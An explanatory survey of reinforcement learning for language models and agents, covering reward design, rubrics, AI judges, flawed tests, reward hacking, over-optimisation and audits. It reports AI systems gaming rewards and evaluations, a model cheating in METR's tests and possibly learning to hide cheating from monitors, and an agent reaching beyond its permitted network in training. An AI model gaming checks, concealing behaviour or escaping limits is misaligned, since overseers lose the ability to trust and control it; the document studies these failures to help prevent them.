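The ceiling of 0.61 is the value Khatri and colleagues fitted for their best method, ScaleRL, on a model with 8 billion parameters. The other numbers are invented. In their longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The results followed the prediction closely. Three separate runs suggested an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling.

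The ceiling depends on the method as well as the task. In an earlier version of the training method, calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it, although they slowed early progress. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute. Several popular adjustments, such as changing how advantages are scaled, mostly affected how quickly training approached the ceiling.

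People finished their part of the work before these runs began. The model practised repeatedly on about 52,000 problems, and the researchers tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. They permanently dropped any problem that the model got right at least 90% of the time, since the model had little left to learn from it. A model that keeps improving will therefore need harder problems, and a person or a machine will have to supply the answers.

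Predictions are less reliable for other kinds of problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training, then continued to step 350, almost doubling the computing. Scores on maths tests stayed close to the predictions, while those on coding and planning tests varied more. Over the first 200 steps, the S-shaped curve was often nearly indistinguishable from a formula in which each doubling of computing brings the same gain. After that, a model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the steady-gain formula, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Early results may therefore not show how close a model is to its ceiling.

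### Does the training add abilities?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero might have learned new ways to solve problems, or it might have become more likely to use methods it already had. To distinguish the two, researchers let a model try each problem many times. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

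1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and the original model solves the first on 10% of attempts and the second on 1%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one. Pass@1024 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

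Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They tested several families of models on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when given one or a few attempts, but the original models did better when given many. The original models could also already produce the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original model limits what this training can achieve. A model could, however, learn new methods by imitating a stronger model's solutions.

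*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports this view. Training changed which answers the models gave but did not reshape the internal signals associated with arithmetic errors.

Other researchers argue that an overall score can hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, including some from a test it had not trained on. Even more problems became unsolvable, so the overall score did not show these gains. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had initially failed in all eight attempts, the trained model's pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's.

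*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. The network's internal features barely change during training, so the model improves mostly on easy problems. It can learn to solve harder ones, but then forgets some of the easy ones. It forgets less on unfamiliar kinds of tasks, so its overall performance on them improves.

Cheng and colleagues found evidence for both sides in October 2026. They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 48,000 maths problems. On most tests where accuracy on the first attempt (pass@1) rose, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) fell. But on BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on one coding test.

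They also compared the methods used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that the original model had not used for that question. In one programming problem, the original model always compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster search.

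The original model may be able to use a method that doesn't appear in 16 of its answers. If a method appears in 5% of answers on average, the chance that all 16 lack it is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing methods could explain both the gains and the losses in pass@1024.

The evidence is therefore stronger that training changes existing behavior than that it creates entirely new methods. Such a change can still make a large practical difference, because a method that works once in 1,000 attempts is of little use to someone who asks a question once. Rare success also limits learning from a final score alone. With 16 answers per question, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 gives only a 1.6% chance that any of them is correct. If none is, every advantage is zero. Long tasks make this problem worse.

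### Scoring answers with a rubric

An answer key is little help with a request for medical advice or a short story. Gunjal and colleagues address tasks of this kind in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). A language model receives a question and a good reference answer, and writes a rubric for that question. Each item has a title, a description and a weight, and belongs to one of four categories:

- *Essential* items are facts or safety checks without which the answer is invalid.
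- *Important* items cover key reasoning and completeness.
- *Optional* items cover style or extra depth.
- *Pitfall* items cover mistakes and omissions that are common.

A judge can then check each item, and a program can combine the results. One simple rule is

reward = total weight of the items the answer meets / total weight of all items

Suppose someone asks how to treat a minor burn. The rubric might give a weight of 5 to advising them to cool the burn under running water, 3 to explaining when to see a doctor, 2 to avoiding the common mistake of recommending butter, and 1 to brevity. An answer that leaves out the cooling but meets the other three items scores 6/11, or 0.55. An answer that meets only the cooling item scores 5/11, or 0.45. The simple rule would favour an answer that the rubric counts as invalid. A developer could fix this by setting the reward to zero whenever an essential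 item is missing.

In this design, people may write the reference answers and the instructions for making rubrics, and a language model does the rest. The model can make thousands of rubrics cheaply, but a good feature of an answer earns no reward if the reference answer lacks it and the model doesn't add it to the rubric.

Rubrics can also help when an answer key exists. A model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning and still get full marks under an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps. It also cites work that got better results by using answer keys for closed questions and rubrics for open ones than by using either alone.

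For some tasks the judge has to examine more than text. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes ZeroGUI, a system for training agents that operate a computer. Its judge looks at screenshots to decide whether the agent completed the task, without seeing the agent's own claim of success. The system asks the judge several times and counts the task as complete only if the judge approves it every time. If a judge wrongly approved 10% of failures at random, requiring three approvals would reduce that to 0.1%. Repetition would not help if the judge misread the same screenshot the same way each time.

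### Training the judge and the tasks as well

A fixed judge can become less accurate as the policy changes, and a fixed set of tasks can become too easy. In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) let the policy, the judge and the tasks change together. They tested the system on agents that operate a desktop computer, agents that play a text-based game and models that write programs.

In the first two settings, a task takes many steps. A check at the end gives the outcome O, which is +1 for success and −1 for failure. The judge also looks at each step three times and gives a verdict S of +1 or −1 each time. The policy's reward for a step is

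R = O + average of the three verdicts

If the agent succeeds and two of the three verdicts on a step are positive, R = 1 + 1/3 ≈ 1.33. With the same verdicts in a failed attempt, R = −1 + 1/3 ≈ −0.67.

The judge then learns from a reward of R × S for each verdict. In the successful attempt, a positive verdict receives +1.33 and a negative one −1.33. In the failed attempt, a positive verdict receives −0.67 and a negative one +0.67. So whenever the verdicts are split, the judge learns to give the verdict that matches the outcome. This can be wrong for an individual step, since a failed attempt may contain many good steps, but such errors can average out over many attempts.

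The third component adjusts the tasks. If the agent succeeds on more than 80% of attempts at a task, a language model rewrites the task to be harder. If the agent succeeds on fewer than 20%, the model makes the task easier, for example by adding a hint about a mistake the judge has noticed. The system keeps the new version only if the agent's success rate moves in the intended direction and stays within the limits.

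| What learns during training | Desktop tasks, familiar | Desktop tasks, new kinds | Text game, new tasks | Programming (LiveBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 40.4% | 16.1% | 44.9% | 31.3% |
| The policy | 48.3% | 19.8% | 59.3% | 38.8% |
| The policy and the judge | 49.6% | 20.0% | 61.8% | 40.0% |
| The policy, the judge and the tasks | 52.1% | 21.3% | 63.6% | 43.2% |

Each addition helped, but most of the improvement came from training the policy with a fixed judge. On new kinds of desktop task, for example, this training accounted for 3.7 of the 5.2 percentage points of improvement. The 230 familiar desktop tasks appear to be the ones used for training, so the results on new tasks are a better guide to what the agent learned.

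The judge's accuracy on individual steps also rose, from 86.0% to 91.3% for desktop tasks and from 47.0% to 56.4% for the text game. These figures measure agreement with the majority verdict of a stronger AI model, so they do not measure how often people would agree with the judge.

Wang and colleagues then trained an agent using only the improved judge's verdicts on each step. It did better than an agent trained only on the final result of human-written checks. Using a judge this way could save a lot of work, because someone normally has to write a script to check each desktop task. However, the judge had already learned from the results of such scripts. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can make good use of earlier human work, but not how well it would perform on tasks for which nobody has written a check.

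### Five levels of human supervision

Yang and colleagues organise these methods into five levels according to what people have to keep supplying during training:

| Level | Source of the reward and the tasks | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| L0: supervision of each instance | A separate answer, test or preference for each task | All of these targets |
| L1: evaluation based on human criteria | A reward model, rubric or AI judge that can score many answers | The preferences, examples or criteria behind it |
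| L2: reward beyond human evaluation | The model's confidence, agreement between its answers, existing reference texts, or results in an environment | Most of the tasks and environments, and often the rules and tools |
| L3: experience beyond human design | The system also creates or selects tasks and environments as it learns | Broad goals, limits and starting conditions |
| L4: autonomous co-evolution | The policy, rewards, tasks and environments all develop together | The overall purpose, safety limits and independent oversight |

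DeepSeek-R1-Zero's maths training belongs at L0 because every new problem needs a new reference answer, even though no person scored the model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's comparisons belong at L0 and the reward model at L1. RLAnything has features of L3 because it rewrites its own tasks, but its outcome checks still rely on human work. L4 is an ideal that no existing system has reached.

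Higher levels require less ongoing human work, but their rewards may be less reliable. For example, one L2 reward is based on agreement between a model's answers. If 10 of its 16 answers to a problem contain the same mistake, rewarding the majority answer will reinforce the mistake. At L3, a system may create tasks that are impossible or that all test the same skill. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend testing the quality of the feedback and the tasks separately from the policy's abilities.

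### When the tests are wrong

Even at L0, the checks contain human errors. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the collection of software bugs on which DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.2%, and found flawed tests in 82 of them (59.4%). The audit focused on problems that models often failed, so the share in the full collection is probably lower. OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a related collection, are broken.

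Developers use these collections mainly to measure models, but a similar flaw in a training set would affect what a model learns. Suppose a test requires an error message that the bug description never mentions. A policy writes four sound repairs, and only one uses the required wording. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so GRPO gives that repair an advantage of +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each. The policy learns to guess the test writer's wording and becomes less likely to write the other three repairs. If none of the four uses the right wording, all the advantages are zero and the computation is wasted.

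A test can also be too lenient. If it tries only positive numbers, a program that crashes on negative ones earns the same reward as a correct program. Training on that reward doesn't teach the policy to handle negative numbers, so it can keep writing programs that crash on them even if it never deliberately looks for gaps in the tests.

Random errors do less damage. Let a be the chance that a correct answer fails and b the chance that a wrong answer passes. The average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer is

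(1 − a) − b

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the difference is 0.6 instead of 1. Learning is slower but still favours correct answers. A flawed test does more harm because it fails the same kind of correct answer every time, and a long training run may use the same problem many times.

Automatic test writing can copy such errors. In the programming version of RLAnything, the judge is a model that writes new tests. Wang and colleagues count a program as correct if it passes all the original tests, and reward a valid new test for each incorrect program it catches. If a flawed original test fails a working program, the judge gets more reward for writing a new test that fails it too.

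For some of their example data, DeepSeek's researchers had a language model write programs that generated possible tests for contest problems. They discarded any test that rejected solutions known to be correct, then selected tests that rejected known incorrect ones. This catches many errors without anyone reading each test, but a test could still reject a correct solution that works differently from all the known ones.

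## How optimisation exploits errors in the reward

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, regardless of why it scored well. A policy can therefore learn to exploit faulty tests and other errors in the reward.

Christiano's 2016 essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning describes a game-playing agent that can't always see its true reward, so it learns to estimate its score from the picture on the screen. When its character stands beside the score display, the score looks higher. For instance, if the display shows 250, a thin character to its left might look like a 1, and the agent would read 1,250. If the agent trains on this estimate, it will learn to stand by the display instead of playing.

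OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race, but the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could score highly without finishing the course.

### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

A *proxy reward* is any reward used in training in place of the judgement people would give on full consideration, which researchers call the true or "gold" reward. *Reward hacking* means earning a high proxy reward without doing the intended task. For programming, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) defines a hack as a solution that scores above one threshold on the tests used in training and below another on a withheld set of tests.

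*Over-optimisation* means training past the point at which a rising proxy reward goes with falling true quality. It describes a trend over time, while reward hacking describes a kind of behaviour. Both differ from an ordinary prediction error and from a policy that simply fails:

| Problem | Proxy reward | True quality | Example with the table-clearing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Wrong for some behaviour | Unaffected until a policy trains on it | The reward model gives a high score to a recording of a dirty bowl hidden under a napkin |
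| A policy that fails | Low | Low | The robot drops the bowls |
| Reward hacking | High | Low | The robot hides dirty bowls under napkins |
| Over-optimisation | Rising | Falling | With more practice, the robot hides more bowls and empties fewer |

Reward hacking can happen without a decline in quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that revised a language model's instructions to raise its score from an AI judge. One revision raised the judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model became no more precise at its task of identifying defects.

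### Why unattended training might go wrong

The case for expecting trouble when nobody is watching has four premises:

1. Every proxy reward is wrong about some behaviour.
2. Training favours the behaviour that the proxy overrates.
3. Longer training finds more of it.
4. If no person is watching, nobody notices.

If all four hold, an agent that practises alone for long enough will get worse while its score improves. Each premise has exceptions.

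A proxy can give inaccurate rewards and still identify the best answer. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that always equals the true reward plus a constant. It ranks answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer still chooses the best one. However, this exception is narrow. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy is impossible to hack only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

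The second premise leaves out errors that do no harm and some that help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of answers. In the simplest version, training pushes each answer by its probability multiplied by its advantage. Suppose a mediocre answer has a true reward of 0.5 and a starting probability of 50%. The best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, and all the others have a reward of zero. The average reward is then 0.26.

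| Reward used in training | Push on the mediocre answer | Push on the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.26) = 0.12 | 0.01 × (1 − 0.26) = 0.0074 |
| A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer zero | 0.5 × (0 − 0.01) = −0.005 | 0.01 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.0099 |

Training with the correct reward initially pushes the policy towards the mediocre answer about 16 times as strongly as towards the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck near such mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. The wrong reward steers the policy away from the mediocre answer and towards the best one. Errors that underrate bad answers are usually harmless, since training would have discouraged those answers anyway.

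True quality may keep rising even when a proxy overrates some answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent random noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same spread, the true reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy.

The third premise depends on how likely the agent is to find the exploit. If an exploit appears in one answer in a million, a system that picks the best of 16 answers will see it on about one prompt in 62,500. Shang and colleagues show that errors on such improbable answers barely affect training, but only for a limited period. Their guarantee requires the initial probability of wrongly scored answers to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers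 during training, so it would have produced a one-in-a-million exploit about five times even if training had never made the exploit more common.

People can catch a failure like the one in Road Runner by examining recordings afterwards. But they can also miss an exploit while watching it. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. This fooled the people giving the feedback, so watching more episodes from the same angle would not have helped them.

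The argument shows that unattended training can go wrong, but not how soon. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how far a policy can train on a proxy before its true quality falls.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

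They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n sampling does not change any network, but a larger n still optimises more strongly for the proxy score.

#### The distance from the starting policy

To compare results at different stages, the researchers measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point, using the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If π is the new policy and π₀ is the starting policy, then

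KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)), over answers y written by the new policy

Suppose half of the starting policy's answers are short and half are long, and the new policy gives short answers 90% of the time. If nothing else has changed, the divergence is

0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

The divergence is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It is zero when two policies are identical. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues calculated it as log n − (n − 1)/n.

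They found that the results followed simple curves when they used the square root of the divergence, d = √KL, as the distance:

- best-of-n sampling: true reward = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The true reward is measured relative to the starting policy's average, so it begins at zero. The constant a describes how quickly optimisation raises the true reward at first, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later.

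Take a = 1 and b = 0.1 in the first formula:

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | True reward, d(1 − 0.1d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| about 7 × 10⁴³ | 100 | 10 | 0 |

With these invented constants, the true reward peaks at d = 5 and returns to its starting value at d = 10. Reaching the peak would require sampling impractically many answers. The largest best-of-n experiment used 60,000. The measured curves did turn down, so the peak came much earlier for at least some of the real reward models.

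In the formula for reinforcement learning, log d grows slowly, so the decline is more gradual. The true reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, it peaks at d ≈ 4.5 and returns to zero at d ≈ 12.2. The formula does not hold very close to the starting policy, where it would give an infinitely steep rise.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, although one might expect a more capable policy to find the errors sooner.

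Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward, which random noise in the scores can't explain, mainly to distribution shift. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, so the model learns to give longer answers higher scores. The policy then produces answers longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

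#### What later experiments confirmed and revised

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall with different models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO that train no separate reward model. A quadratic formula in d, like the best-of-n curve, fit about equally well, so these results do not show which formula is right.

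*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which the true reward, instead of rising and then falling, declines from the start, or declines first and then recovers.

Small KL distances are not always safe, either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a language model as it trained on legal questions with a proxy reward:

| Training step (of 476) | KL | Proxy reward | Correct answers on 84 withheld questions |
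|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

The drop from 42 correct answers to 28 could partly be chance. But in a larger test of 320 questions at the end of training, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, which leaves little doubt that accuracy fell. The answers also became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. A small, targeted change can do a lot of damage if the exploit is close to what the policy already does.

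Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, they argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

With few comparisons, log M is the smaller number, and moving the policy further brings no benefit. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reward and log M explained 99.0%, so it was hard to tell from that experiment which fitted better. The evidence for the square root was stronger with the larger proxies.

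Under either formula, extra labels bring rapidly diminishing returns. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases it by only 40%. At one minute per comparison, the labelling would take a person 5,000 hours instead of 10. No people provided labels in these experiments or in the 2022 study, and human judgements may behave differently.

### Frozen reward models in nine Atari games

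*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when the judgements stop. The agents first imitated human demonstrations, then trained on a reward model that learned from comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In the fullest version, the system collected 500 comparisons at the start and another 6,300 during 50 million steps of training. In most runs, a program judged the comparisons using the hidden game score.

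The agents beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and outplayed people in two. The researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This should have made learning easier, because the new agent had a fully trained reward model from its first step.

The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its predicted reward rose sharply while its game score fell sharply, because it had learned to exploit errors in the reward model.

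Three of these frozen models failed even though, unlike the reward model behind the endless rallies in Pong, they had learned from comparisons throughout a successful run. A reward model can therefore be good enough to train one agent and fail with another, perhaps because the second agent explores different behaviour.

When people kept comparing clips during training, agents still found exploits, and performance sometimes dropped for a while. But once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips people compared, and their new answers lowered the reward predicted for it. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback.

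### Cheating in a 2026 evaluation

More capable models may also exploit automatic tests. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take.

The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimated time horizon depended mostly on how the evaluators counted these attempts:

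| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest. The model's behaviour was the same in each calculation, so the difference comes entirely from a judgement about which successes were legitimate.

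These results come from testing, so they do not show how the model learned to cheat. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often the model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions. If a developer used similar tests as a training reward and counted cheating attempts as successes, training would make them more common.

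Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate a proxy, which the models of 2022 were too weak to do. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, so extrapolating the 2022 curves to such a model would be risky.

### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

A *KL penalty* subtracts an amount from the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. Training then maximises

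average proxy reward − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this formula multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(proxy reward / β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose an exploit starts with a probability of one in a million and earns 10 points more than every other answer. With β = 1, its probability rises by a factor of about 22,000, to 2%. With β = 0.5, it rises to 99.8%. The penalty can therefore keep an exploit rare or barely restrain it, depending on β. A strong penalty also holds back useful changes, because it applies to every departure from the starting policy.

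Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve the true reward at any given KL distance in their experiments. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, so it worked like *early stopping*, which means ending training before quality declines. They caution that other training settings might give a different result.

Neither method requires human time during training. But the proxy reward keeps rising after quality peaks, so choosing β or the stopping point requires an independent measure of quality. Comparing answers from ten saved versions of a policy with the original's, on 100 prompts per version, would take people about 17 hours at one minute per comparison. Each version's win rate would still have a standard error of around 5 percentage points, so the comparisons could easily miss a small decline.

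The formula by Aouad and colleagues suggests that the permitted KL should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data would justify about 2.3 more nats. The formula does not give the right starting value, which depends on how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble can catch errors that its members do not share. Suppose three reward models give an exploit scores of 9, 8 and 1, and give a good answer 5, 5 and 4. The exploit has the higher average, 6 against 4.7. But if the system uses the lowest score, the good answer ranks higher, with 4 against 1. Liu and colleagues used the lowest of three ratings for towel folding.

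*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared averaging the scores of several reward models with two more cautious rules, taking the lowest score and deducting points when the models disagree. With best-of-n sampling, the researchers saw no over-optimisation under either cautious rule, but averaging failed to prevent it when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

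Ensembles can use the same human labels as a single model, so they mainly require more computation. *Scalable Ensembling* reduced this computation by using one network with three separate outputs, which performed about as well as three full networks. However, an ensemble does little to protect against errors in the labels themselves, such as a preference for long summaries, because all its members will probably learn the same errors.

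Other recent methods change how the policy learns from scores that may be wrong. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reweights answers according to the risk that the reward model has the wrong sign for their advantage, which would encourage a bad answer or discourage a good one. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict each update to directions associated with training free of reward hacking, though someone still has to establish that this training was free of it. On maths problems, the restriction delayed the use of shortcuts and preserved more of the model's ability.

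### Fresh labels and independent audits

Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of collecting new human comparisons as the policy changes. They assumed that people relabel at k evenly spaced points, that a and b stay the same, and that the distances covered between those points add up. The true reward then increases by

b × d × log k

With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 5, training on a single reward model gives a true reward of 1.8. Dividing the same distance among four successive models raises the true reward to about 4.6. Each further doubling of the number of models would add 1.4, but the formula must break down at some point. The researchers did not test the formula with repeated rounds of labelling.

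In the study by Ibarz and colleagues, 6,800 comparisons at four seconds each would take about seven and a half hours. This is little work for 50 million training steps, but the person has to be available throughout training. People can also introduce new errors. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, human labellers tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent moved in promising directions, but the resulting rewards trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour.

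New labels can correct an exploit only if it appears in the clips people see. If a table-clearing robot hides bowls in 1% of its clips, a random sample of 300 clips has a 95% chance of including at least one example. If it does so in 0.1% of clips, the chance is 26%.

An *audit* uses judgements or tests kept out of training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking a finished system against withheld human judgements and prompts designed to provoke failures, because a high reward-model score is not enough. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* uses withheld tests to audit programs.

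The rarer an exploit is, the more time people need to spend on audits to detect it. If auditors watch 300 randomly chosen episodes and never see a particular exploit, they can be about 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 1% of episodes. For the table-clearing robot, at a minute and a half per episode, that takes seven and a half hours. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 episodes and 75 hours. Both estimates assume that the auditors recognise the exploit whenever they see it.

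An audit also stops being independent if developers keep adjusting the system until it passes, because the audit then becomes another proxy. Yang and colleagues warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they rely less on independent evidence, so separate checks matter more as people do less of the scoring.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly enough for OpenAI's monitoring and METR's own tests to catch it. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on whether its written reasoning looked acceptable, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. If a later model showed much less cheating, METR would not necessarily be reassured, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Determining whether the model cheated less or hid it better would require access to OpenAI's internal systems, which an ordinary evaluation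 before release does not provide.

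## Simulated environments and learned world models

An agent needs somewhere to practise as well as a reward. Thousands of attempts at clearing a table would occupy a real robot for a long time and break many plates. A *simulation* replaces the robot and the table with a computer program that takes the current state and the agent's action and returns the next state. The agent can practise in it for as long as the computing budget allows.

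### Three kinds of simulation

- A *hand-built simulator* follows rules that programmers have written. For the table, they would enter the shape and weight of each dish and the equations for friction and collisions.
- A *learned world model* is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what follows an action. Nobody tells it about friction, but it can pick up the effects from videos of sliding plates.
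- A *language model that plays the environment* describes the next state in words. If the robot tips a bowl over the bin, the model might write that the leftovers fall in and the bowl is now empty. Much of its knowledge comes from text it learned from before it saw any recordings of the task.

| Kind of simulation | Where its rules come from | What it returns | A typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
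| Hand-built simulator | Programmers | Exact positions and speeds | It leaves out an effect, such as wet plates sticking together |
| Learned world model | Recordings | Predicted images | It predicts badly in situations that the recordings lack |
| Language model | General text, often with some recordings | A written description | It describes a plausible result that would not happen |

Video games are a special case because the game program is the environment itself, so an agent practises under the same rules it will face when it plays for real.

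### Cheap trials without a judgement

Simulation makes trials cheap and safe, but it does not determine which behaviour is good. A simulator can calculate that a bowl comes to rest two centimetres from the edge of the table, but a person still has to decide whether that is acceptable. In the formula for total cost, simulation therefore lowers the cost of a trial but not the cost of a judgement.

Yang and colleagues also separate the source of an agent's experience from the signal that evaluates it. They add that a generated task is useless for learning unless something can evaluate the outcome. Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they adapted desktop tasks during training, because a task with a different goal needed a new program to check the result. They prepared in advance altered versions of 47 of the 230 training tasks, along with their checks.

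A simulator can make a written reward easier to compute because it stores the exact position of every plate, which would otherwise have to be inferred from camera images. It can also produce episodes for people to judge, as ReQueST does. In both cases people still set the standard, either by writing the reward or by judging the episodes.

The safety benefit of simulation is large when real mistakes would be permanent. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* that an agent practising on a real website might permanently delete something, and that most such environments can't be reliably reset.

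Training environments may not be isolated. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent reached outside its permitted network, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

### OpenAI Five and 45,000 years of practice

In April 2019, a program called OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. The program trained by playing against copies of itself, and *OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions* (OpenAI, 2019) puts this training at about 45,000 years of play over ten months.

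In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) ran each game at about half its normal speed, because this let them run more than twice as many games at once. They generated a huge amount of gameplay by running games in parallel on between 80,000 and 172,800 CPUs.

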